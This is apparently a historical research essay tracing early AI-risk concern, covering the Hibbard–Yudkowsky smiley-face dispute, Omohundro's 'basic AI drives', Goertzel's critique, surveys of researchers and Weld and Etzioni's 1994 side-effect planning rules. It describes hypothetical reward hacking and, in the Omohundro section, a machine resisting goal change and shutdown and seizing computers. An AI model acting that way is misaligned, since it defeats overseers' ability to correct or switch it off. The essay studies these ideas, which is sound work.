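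The earliest recorded contact is from October 2002, when Ben Goertzel posted about Hibbard's book on SL4, a mailing list used by Yudkowsky and his circle. Hibbard replied to a critic there but, because he wasn't a subscriber, asked Goertzel to forward the message if necessary. In December Yudkowsky wrote that he had read the book, and asked Hibbard to read *Creating Friendly AI* in return.

Hibbard's worry was therefore in print 20 months before his first known contact with the network, and he very probably reached it independently. He traced his interest to an AI course he took in 1969, but he remembered expecting machines to have a dramatic effect on humanity, which isn't quite the same as fearing them. He may have got some of the fear from Joy's essay, which he had read by 2001. If so, he and Joy don't count as two separate origins of the concern, though Hibbard's remedy was his own.

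### The smiling faces

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's machine just as well as happy people. Three years later, in a draft chapter for a book Bostrom was editing, he replaced the mannequins with microscopic smiley faces and asked whether they would end up covering the galaxy.

Suppose the engineers train the recognizer on a million pictures. It might learn the rule "this is a happy person" or the rule "this has the shape of a smile". If both rules give the right answer for every picture, the engineers can't tell from the training results which one it learned. The machine behaves well while it is weak, because it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it can rearrange matter as it likes, tiny smiles are much easier to produce than happy people, and under the second rule they earn the same reward. Yudkowsky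 pointed out that by then people's frowns would count for almost nothing against so many smiles.

Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do and wouldn't be fooled. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page on the dispute, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a drawing from a face.

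This reply misses the point, because the machine might be able to distinguish smiley faces from people and still get its reward from the faces. Hibbard himself had stated the principle behind the objection in 2003, when he told the list that "values and intelligence are independent". He meant that a machine could apply any amount of intelligence to satisfying a given set of values. If so, more intelligence won't correct a badly chosen reward.

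Hibbard gave a better answer in a 2004 paper, which proposed that the recognizer keep learning and that the people it currently recognizes be able to correct it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. That seems too harsh, since people could at least fix early mistakes. But the machine would still decide who counted as a person, and if it ever counted mannequins as people, they could outvote everyone else.

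In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (September 2012) gave up the proposal for a different reason. He now thought the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He cited Daniel Dewey and Marcus Hutter, Legg's old supervisor, for the general problem, and called the smiley-face argument moot. The two failures are closely related, however, because in both it is easier for the machine to change what produces its reward than to improve the lives of people as they are.

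That December the institute gave Hibbard a prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behavior and made him a research associate, according to the list of his work in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. He had been criticizing the institute for nine years by then, and a later list of its associates would not show that he began as an outside critic.

### The charge that the institute ignored politics

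Hibbard cared more about the politics of AI than about how machines would recognize smiles. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), he argued that the corporations and governments that could afford $5 billion computers, not researchers, would choose the values of the most dangerous machines, and that they would choose profit or power. He thought only a public movement could force them to protect everybody else, by pressing for regulation and an agency to enforce it. He complained about the prediction in *Creating Friendly AI* that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable".

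Yudkowsky answered within about a day. He thought there was nothing to fight over, because anyone who understood how to give an AI chosen values would also know how to choose fair ones, and anyone who didn't would destroy the world by accident, whatever values they had in mind. He listed and rejected six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics, including that no AI would suddenly pull ahead of the others by improving itself and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

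He then challenged Hibbard to name a single regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard eventually sent the institute a draft, but the argument had become bitter by then. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

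Goertzel thought they disagreed mainly about speed. If machines become superintelligent almost overnight, voters and regulators won't have time to act. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, and thought frightened voters would demand action during that time. He considered Joy's ban impossible and unregulated AI almost certainly unsafe, so he supported regulation as the best of several bad choices.

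By 2005 Yudkowsky had a new theory that an AI should work out what humanity would collectively want and act on that. If it found no clear answer, it would decline to create a superintelligent mind. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) asked what would then stop somebody else from creating one. He also doubted that a small nonprofit could beat Google, IBM or the Department of Defense to AI. If the nonprofit succeeded, he expected the government to take over the project, as it had suppressed a Wisconsin professor's work on encryption in the 1970s.

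Yudkowsky had considered regulation and given reasons for dismissing it, so it isn't quite fair to say that the institute ignored politics. But Hibbard was right about who would build the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop them by treaty. Hibbard did not get his view on this question from the institute, which took more than a decade to accept part of it.

### Omohundro's argument from economics

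Steve Omohundro trained as a physicist, worked on machine learning, and ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems that was trying to build self-improving software. In September 2007 he spoke at the Singularity Summit about how such software would behave. He published the argument the next year as *The Basic AI Drives*, in the proceedings of the Memphis AGI conference.

Omohundro started from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it scored outcomes with a utility function and chose the action with the highest expected utility:

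EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(o) is that outcome's utility. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes effort, like a driver who keeps circling among three cities because he always prefers the next one. A machine that can redesign itself has a reason to remove such waste, so Omohundro expected it to become more like the agent in the theorem.

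Suppose a machine values only winning at chess and expects to win 1,000 more games. Its owners offer to make it love poetry instead, after which it would win none. It judges the offer by the goal it has now, so it compares 0 wins with 1,000 and refuses.

If there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch the machine off before it plays again, it can expect to win 0.8 × 1,000, or 800, games by doing nothing. If it can prevent the shutdown by spending time in which it would have won 50 games, it can expect to win 950, so it protects itself. It would also gain from more computers, whoever owned them. The machine doesn't need a survival instinct or any dislike of people to do these things.

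Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and he expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers deliberately counteracted them. He allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that might accept a new goal to reach an agreement with others. His conclusion depends on the machine behaving like an agent with a fixed utility function. Many programs don't behave this way, and Russell later designed his assistance games to avoid it.

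In December 2002, five years before Omohundro's talk, Yudkowsky made part of this argument to Hibbard on SL4. He said that a simple reward-driven machine would delete the parts of itself that could change its goals, for the same reason that the chess machine would resist being changed to love poetry.

Omohundro could have derived the argument from economics without having seen that message, since it follows in a few steps from expected utility. But his paper thanks Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Legg and Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute, for discussing his ideas. He gave his talk at the institute's conference, so the talk isn't evidence that he was worried before he met them. His concern therefore doesn't count as an independent arrival. His formulation has a better claim to independence, because he derived self-protection, stable goals and the pursuit of resources from one premise, in terms that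 any economist could check. Russell and Norvig cited the paper in their textbook the following year.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Few AI researchers were closer to the institute than Goertzel. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in many years, and Yudkowsky printed the line at the front of the work. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI, and he took the title of the institute's director of research.

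In October 2010, while he was still one of its advisers, Goertzel published a blog post against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted it. The idea was that anybody who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and couldn't find a clear argument for this, so he assembled one from four premises:

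1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself suddenly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its designers had proved it friendly, the resulting machine probably wouldn't respect people's right to exist.

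Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. He argued that human values had changed many times and so were probably quite robust. He expected fairly gradual progress until a machine had obviously become as intelligent as a very intelligent person, and accepted that a sudden leap was possible only after that.

He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into one. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as "artificial toddlers", study their behavior, and then decide whether to continue or pause. Like Legg's strategy, this plan depends on getting enough warning.

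Goertzel had a stake in the dispute because he was trying to build AGI, and several of the institute's sympathizers had told him that his work might kill everybody. But he agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and the later *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) starts from that common ground. The two men differed over how likely the disaster was and how to prevent it. Goertzel had belonged to these circles since the Extropians list, so he can't count as an independent arrival, but he had clearly not adopted the institute's conclusions. He said that Robin Hanson, Kurzweil and even Bostrom also rejected the institute's Scary Idea.

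In the 2012 debate, Goertzel said that turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse struck him as a stupid goal, even if a machine pursued it cleverly. Luke Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only when judged by Goertzel's own goals. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had disagreed about much the same thing six years earlier.

### The AAAI panel

Mainstream AI researchers mostly stayed out of these arguments until 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. He explained to *The New York Times* in 2009 that more and more technologists were talking about superintelligent machines, and he compared their hopes to the Rapture. He said AI scientists would eventually have to give their own assessment.

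Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. Its roughly 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Margaret Boden, and none worked for the Singularity Institute. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits for genetic engineering in 1975. One group studied long-term risks and loss of control, another nearer-term disruption, and a third ethical and legal questions.

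The chairs' interim report that August described general skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. The panel suggested explaining to the public why most researchers weren't worried. But it also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, to reduce surprises.

Singularity talk prompted the panel, and the institute and Kurzweil were two of the main sources of that talk, so the panel did not originate independently of the network. It did reach its own judgment, and it mostly rejected the fear that had prompted it. The panel is therefore better evidence that the network could get the profession's attention than that the profession had reached the same worry separately.

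Some of the panel's members had worked on the safety of AI systems long before. Oren Etzioni co-wrote the 1994 paper on software agents and Asimov's first law. In 2000 Diana Spears, then publishing as Diana Gordon, studied how an agent could keep learning without breaking rules that its designers had already verified. Their interest in verification did not come from the panel, and it probably did not come from Yudkowsky either.

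## Surveys, interviews and citation counts

The AAAI panel reported one collective opinion for about 25 researchers and did not record what each of them had read. Surveys and interviews reach individuals, including many who never took part in mailing-list debates. Tracing the origins of their concern requires asking both where they encountered the idea and how much it worries them, which researchers have seldom done.

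### Alexander Kruel's emails

Alexander Kruel, who interviewed Shane Legg for LessWrong in 2011, sent similar questions to many other people. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 participants. Most were computer scientists, but they also included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

Kruel asked when human-level AI might arrive, how fast it could improve itself, and how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. The table gives some of the answers about extinction, along with other remarks from the same people.

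| | Chance of extinction | Other remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research | 0.01% this century | Awareness of the risk was too low |
| David Plaisted | No figure, but expected people to take precautions | Had wondered about such questions for a long time |
| Peter Bentley | No figure, but very unlikely | Feared only AI "so bad that it kills us by accident" |
| Paul Cohen | Near zero | More worried about wars over water and land |
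| J. Storrs Hall | "Unlikely but not inconceivable" | It would take a military doomsday device |
| Michael Littman | "Epsilon", or almost zero | The public was oversensitive to the risk |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | "Low for the next few months" | Nobody could ensure that all AIs would be friendly |

It would be a mistake to average these answers. Kruel changed his wording along the way, and Schmidhuber was presumably joking.

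The question was also loaded, because to answer it people had to start from the Singularity Institute's picture of the problem. Kruel counted an AGI as "badly done" if it could modify itself and nobody had proved it safe, which is close to the "Scary Idea" that Ben Goertzel had attacked the year before. Abram Demski, a doctoral student who took part, pointed out that badly done AI must have some bad consequences by definition. Some LessWrong readers also objected, and Kruel later replaced a question about making AI "provably friendly" with one about the importance of studying the risks.

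Kruel (2011), in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, reported that most of the experts he had written to hadn't replied, and that a few had replied but asked him not to publish their answers. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, who never replied. Those who did reply may have been unusually interested in the subject or irritated by it.

Kruel's emails could spread the concern he was trying to measure. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints his standard message, which named LessWrong. Nilsson looked at the site before answering and called its goals "extremely important". Kruel welcomed this effect because he hoped researchers who had at least heard of the risk would think twice if they noticed something dramatic. But anyone who began to worry because of his email got the idea from the network.

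Kruel didn't ask people where they had first heard the idea, but a few told him. Alan Bundy, a British AI researcher, knew the worry from public debates with Kevin Warwick, who he said had popularized it. Bundy had a source outside the network, though he doesn't seem to have been persuaded.

Plaisted is a better candidate for independent arrival. He said he was surprised that people weren't more concerned, although AI seemed so difficult that he wasn't worried at the time. He gave no date or source, so it is unclear whether he arrived at the idea independently.

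Demski had come across Yudkowsky's writing three or four years earlier and emailed him about logic. Yudkowsky phoned, explained the danger, and asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic for AI if he found it. Demski said yes, so Yudkowsky wouldn't work with him.

In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman complained that people asked him after every demonstration whether his learning robots were the first step toward Skynet. The question probably came from the *Terminator* films, which have reached far more people than LessWrong has. Littman had heard it for years without becoming worried. In Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he still said that people, not programs, are in charge.

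One LessWrong reader suggested that Kruel also ask about formal theories of ideal AI, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, to see whether people's opinions depended on what they knew. William Uther knew the theories and concluded from them that AI is hard. He thought only a few researchers needed to work on making it safe. Plaisted, who had wondered about the danger for years, said his research didn't specifically deal with these theories. Two people are too few to show a pattern. A larger survey later made the same comparison using the network's own vocabulary.

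### Concern and familiarity

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or studied it at graduate level. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety.

| Term | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
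|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Instrumental convergence is now the usual name for the tendencies that Steve Omohundro called drives, such as self-protection. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Yudkowsky coined the term, so anyone who knows it well has almost certainly met the network's ideas. Field reports in the abstract that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper that figure is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

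Respondents also said whether they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, the share who agreed but barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" must be at least

77% + 63% - 100% = 40%.

The two groups' shares add up to more than 100%, so the overlap between them must be at least the excess. By the same reasoning, at least 14% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control but didn't know the standard name for the idea.

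These people probably hadn't studied the network's writing closely, so their concern may have come from somewhere else, such as their own research, reading Stuart Russell, or films. But Field questioned them roughly a decade after the 2014 cut-off, so they may have met the network's argument without learning its terms. The same answers given in 2005 would be much better evidence of independent arrival.

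Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is also a weak form of concern. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so by the same arithmetic, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms better were somewhat more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate the risks was -0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

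Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research. But worry could also lead people to the research, because someone who becomes concerned independently will often look for books on the subject and learn the vocabulary from them. A person's job could also explain both the knowledge and the worry. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a Cambridge fellowship, and they would probably know the terms and be worried.

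Field also tested whether reading could influence respondents by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about AI misuse. The 87 people who completed this stage hardly changed their minds, whichever text they read. A few minutes of reading evidently does little to change experts' settled opinions. Reading may affect someone differently if they are new to the subject, or if they read for most of a year, as Jaan Tallinn did.

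### Larger surveys and famous names

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not yet appeared when its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote the group's *FAQ* in October 2025. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, gives the main result of the 2023 round: the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%.

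Thousands of people answered the survey, so it is much better evidence than Kruel's emails of how common the concern is, but hardly better evidence of where the concern came from. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. One respondent might have been thinking of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer and another of a war between robot armies. Their answers would look the same, though only the paperclip maximizer would suggest that the network had influenced the respondent.

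Lists of eminent people who are worried are even less useful for this purpose. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quotes the criteria for one such list by the blogger Scott Alexander, who included only highly cited professors and respected scientists at big companies. The list can show that such researchers took the risk seriously by 2015, but it leaves out anyone obscure and dates from after the cut-off.

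A researcher's disagreement with the network isn't good evidence of a separate origin either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who opposed the field's standard views more than the interviewer expected. Many people have joined the field without accepting all of its founders' arguments.

### Who writes papers with whom

Publication records don't depend on anyone's memory. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. AI ethics here means mostly work on fairness, accountability and the harm AI already does. They then looked at which authors had written papers together.

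Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties connected safety researchers to each other or ethics researchers to each other. Connections between the two groups depended on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them.

However, 51% of the authors with at least two papers in the sample had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted these people's ties, but their other figures give a clue. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. If every author belonged to one camp or the other, then for every 100 ties between the camps there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. The share within a camp would be

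(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%.

This matches the published figure, so the calculation apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. The division may be real, but 83.1% probably overstates how sharp it is.

Two clusters do not establish two origins, because communities that began separately and communities that split after a common start can look identical 20 years later. People also tend to write papers with colleagues who study the same thing, so almost any two specialties would form separate clusters.

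Earlier data could help distinguish these histories. If the fields began separately, the gap should already appear in the oldest papers, but if they split later, it should open over time. Roytburg and Miller have no data from before 2020, and they state, without testing it, that AI safety originated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their keywords for safety also include terms such as "corrigibility" and "oracle AI", which are common in the network's writing. Someone who reached the same fear independently and described it in other words might not be counted as a safety researcher.

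Citations would be more useful than co-authorship for studying origins, because they show which author knew the other's work. Roytburg and Miller avoided them partly because citations have a direction, which makes the distance between groups harder to measure. The machine ethicists' reference lists from 2005 to 2007 are better evidence of a separate start than any map of co-authors from the 2020s.

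Some of the separation seems to have come later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe how groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one community, and how that community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

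Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and web forums, and takes a job building language models. People who entered the field that way clearly got their concern from the network. The study therefore helps explain how the concern spread after 2014, but it does not show how many people reached it outside the network.

### A study of first exposure

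None of these studies samples early figures and records how each first encountered the idea. First-hand accounts exist for some people. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind recalls getting into AI safety by reading LessWrong as a graduate student at Harvard. Another safety researcher, who has worked at OpenAI, recalls starting before reading *Superintelligence* and already knowing about MIRI but disliking its approach. That case would be harder to classify because the researcher knew the network's ideas but was not persuaded by them.

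A proper study would begin with people chosen without regard to their fame or opinions about AI, such as a random sample of authors at major AI conferences between 1990 and 2010. It could then add everyone known to have published a warning before 2014. The random sample would include people who never worried, so the study could compare their earlier contact with the network to that of the worried researchers. If 40% of each group had such contact, it probably made little difference. If 40% of the worried researchers had it but only 5% of the others did, influence would be much more likely.

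The researchers would look for the dates when each person first showed concern, first had contact with the network under each of its three boundaries, and first encountered common sources such as Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy. They would also note which harm the person feared. Two raters should classify each case separately, without knowing which organizations the person later joined, and report how often they agreed.

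Many cases would stay undecided, and the results should show that. Suppose that out of 200 worried people, 50 were worried before any contact with the network, 60 had contact first, and the records for the other 90 are unclear. Then between 25% and 70% became worried before any contact. Dropping the unclear cases would give 45%, which looks more precise but assumes that people who left poor records are like those who left good ones.

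Interviewers should ask people how they came to the subject before mentioning Yudkowsky, LessWrong or any other possible source. They should also start soon, because some of the early figures have already died, including Good in 2009 and Minsky in 2016.

Old surveys may help where memories have faded. Littman told Kruel that he had put similar questions to his colleagues at Princeton in 2001 and got interesting answers. If he kept the answers, they would show what a group of academics thought about AI when the Singularity Institute was about a year old and few of them had probably heard of it.

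## Comparing cases: why early warnings left no lasting research program

A research program is work that outlasts its founder, with shared problems, paid researchers, publications and successors. Wiener, de Garis and Joy all warned about AI in print before the Singularity Institute opened, but none of them started a program to study the danger. The institute is still running as MIRI. A less famous proposal from 1994 helps explain the difference, because it had much of what the other early warnings lacked and still led to very little.

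### What followed Joy and de Garis

According to *Bill Joy At TED* (Danaylov, 2010), critics called Joy a Luddite and linked his ideas to those of Samuel Butler and Theodore Kaczynski. In a TED talk some years after the essay, Joy was milder, discussing technologies that excited him as well as those that worried him and advising proceeding with caution. By then he had become a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which set up a $200 million fund in 2006 for defenses against pandemics and bioterrorism. The fund addressed one of the dangers in his essay, but he started nothing similar for AI.

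Joy, a co-founder of Sun, could probably have paid for a small institute himself, but it is hard to say what its staff would have done. A computer scientist who agreed with his call for relinquishment had a reason to stop working but no new problem to work on. Opponents of autonomous weapons have kept a campaign going around a proposed ban, but they had allies who had already won treaties, and they could name a weapon for diplomats to prohibit, while Joy was asking for limits on three whole fields of science.

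De Garis makes a clearer comparison because he proposed two big ideas, evolvable hardware and the artilect war, and only the first caught on. An engineer who read about evolvable hardware could buy a rewritable chip, evolve a circuit and publish the result, whereas someone who read about the artilect war could only take a side or organize a debate. Nobody seems to have taken over the second subject when he retired in 2010, and his reputation can't be the whole reason, since the same eccentric man proposed both ideas.

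### A research problem from 1994

Unlike the warnings from Joy and de Garis, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gave researchers something to solve. Weld and Etzioni were computer scientists at the University of Washington who worked on planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a series of actions to reach a goal.

An ordinary planner accepts any series of actions that achieves its goal. A construction robot told to fill a pothole may fill it and leave a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to free up disk space may delete irreplaceable files.

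Weld and Etzioni gave people two ways to list conditions for the agent to protect. If people instead scored every outcome with a utility function, the planner might have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. Making the agent prove that each action was harmless would also take too long.

The stricter one is called "dont-disturb". Let W₀ be a description of the world at the start and Wⱼ a description of it after the plan's *j*th action. C is the protected condition, and θ picks out a particular case of it, such as a single file. A plan is safe if, at every step *j*,

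if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right, so if a protected condition holds at the start, it has to hold after every action. Because the agent doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong, it could always obey every such constraint by doing nothing, and a list of them can never contradict itself.

Suppose the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape, and the planner is considering deleting paper.tex. It compares the effects of deletion with the condition and finds a violation unless the file is on tape. It then has four options:

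1. *Disavow* the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
2. *Confront* it, if the harm happens only in certain circumstances that the agent can prevent. This fails because deleting a file always removes it.
3. *Evade* it by making the condition true in another way. The agent can copy the file to tape first.
4. *Refuse* the action and look for another way to free up space.

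This check takes little computation. Its running time grows with the number of the action's effects times the length of the condition, so three effects and a two-part condition need about six comparisons.

The weaker constraint, "restore", only applies once the plan is finished. An agent may decompress old mail to search it, for example, but must compress it again afterwards. If the final state is Wₙ and the goal is G, the rule is

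if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The last part makes an exception when the goal requires the change. Protected conditions therefore take priority over a person's orders, which take priority over cleaning up. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can go wrong if the planner chooses an action that makes a permanent mess when another action would have made none.

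Weld and Etzioni acknowledged problems they hadn't solved. They assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its world and was the only thing changing it. They also considered the other half of Asimov's law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, and worried that an agent following it might neglect useful work to keep checking for danger. The greatest practical weakness is that somebody has to think of each condition in advance, so the pothole robot is safe only if someone has already told it about oil on highways.

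Weld and Etzioni described the main contribution of "The First Law of Robotics" as a "call to arms", but their proposal was far more definite than Joy's or de Garis's. It included definitions, an algorithm and a list of open questions that could have supported years of graduate research.

### What came of the proposal

Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory wrote *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), a paper on learning agents, in answer to the call. In her method, a program searches every situation that a new plan could lead to and checks that the plan still obeys rules such as never deleting a user's file. She proved that some kinds of learning can't break certain kinds of rules, so those changes need no further check. For other kinds, one of her methods was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan. In 2001, Pynadath and Tambe presented *Revisiting Asimov's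 First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* at a workshop in Seattle.

Two explicit answers in seven years are too few to count as a research program, even if researchers took up the challenge in a few other papers. Weld and Etzioni themselves moved on mainly to other subjects, such as extracting facts from the web.

Researchers returned to the problem about two decades later. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda for the 2015 open letter, quotes Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless people can make them safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) then listed "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five problems for machine learning researchers. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over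 a vase in its path.

Amodei and colleagues mentioned Weld and Etzioni's 1994 proposal among earlier calls for safety work. They cited a 2012 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, for an earlier version of the side-effects problem. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for changing the environment, since nobody can list everything that might be damaged. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, cites Weld and Etzioni as an example of writing out each constraint, an approach it calls "labor-intensive and brittle".

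Planning researchers returned to the subject in 2022 with *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues. They counted a fact as a side effect if a plan changed it and the goal didn't require the change. This is close to what "restore" forbids, except that users no longer have to list the facts. Klassen's team also considered harm to others, as when oil from a robot truck keeps a beaver from reaching a tree. They said that planning researchers seemed to have overlooked the problem of incomplete goals, and credited Amodei's team with raising it. They didn't cite Weld and Etzioni. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) built on the papers by Klassen's and Amodei's teams, and didn't cite Weld and Etzioni either.

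These omissions aren't proof, but researchers who call a subject overlooked would very likely cite a well-known conference paper on it if they had it in mind. Planning researchers apparently got the problem from machine learning, 28 years after two people in their own field had formulated it.

Klassen and colleagues suggest that the neglect arose because people usually design a planning program's world by hand for one task, so it often has no way to represent the vase or its breaking. Pozanco and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. They solved 123 of 1,847 standard test problems with a method that put making the fewest changes ahead of everything else. In about 63% of those 123, the plan that would normally count as optimal already changed as little as possible. The solved problems were the easier ones, so the figure may not hold for harder ones.

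### Five explanations

According to GiveWell's notes from a February 2014 conversation with Russell, he thought the main obstacle to research on AI risk was that researchers had no technical framework for studying it. He also said that some of his colleagues took warnings as attacks on their field by people who feared technology, and that most had more immediate problems to work on.

The table tests this diagnosis and four other explanations against five cases. "Yes" means that the obstacle was present.

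| | Joy | De Garis | Weld and Etzioni | Machine ethics | Singularity Institute to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy was not research | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No technical framework | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| No patron for this work | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Cost to reputation | Some | Some | Little sign | Some | High |
| AI too weak to seem urgent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
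| **Lasting program** | No | No | No | Yes, small | Yes, small |

The type of remedy proposed explains well why Joy's and de Garis's warnings left no lasting research program. It does not explain why Weld and Etzioni's warning left none, since they asked for the kind of work that computer scientists do.

Russell's diagnosis fits two of the cases poorly. Weld and Etzioni had a framework but founded nothing, while the Singularity Institute lasted for more than a decade without much of a framework. In 2013 its leaders, by then at MIRI, met Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says he still needs to describe open problems in friendly AI as quickly as possible. Luke Muehlhauser says that the institute spent most of its history working on strategy, building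 a community and teaching rationality, and that he turned to technical research only at the beginning of 2013.

Russell could reply that Weld and Etzioni's framework was for agents that know everything about a simple world, which isn't what he had in mind. He was also explaining why academics stayed away, not how a nonprofit can survive. Muehlhauser found that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategy did, which supports Russell's explanation.

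Funding fits the cases in the table best, if it means continued support for this particular work. Weld and Etzioni thanked the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation for grants, but those presumably supported their research on planning and software agents in general. Once they moved on, nobody's job depended on continuing the work. Machine ethicists had university posts and some government funding, and the Singularity Institute had donors who cared about its cause. Joy, however, could have paid for work himself, so his lack of funding was probably a result of his remedy, which left nothing to fund.

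Reputation doesn't explain well which programs lasted. Of the five cases, the Singularity Institute had the worst standing among AI researchers, but it lasted, and it didn't depend on them for jobs or grants. Weld and Etzioni published at the field's main American conference and had successful careers, but their warning didn't lead to a lasting program. Reputation probably explains why so few academics joined the institute, and why DeepMind's first safety researcher would work on the subject only part-time.

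The weakness of AI was an obstacle for both the Singularity Institute and Weld and Etzioni's project, so it can't explain why only the institute lasted. It may explain why even the institute stayed small. Machine ethicists avoided this obstacle by worrying about machines that already existed.

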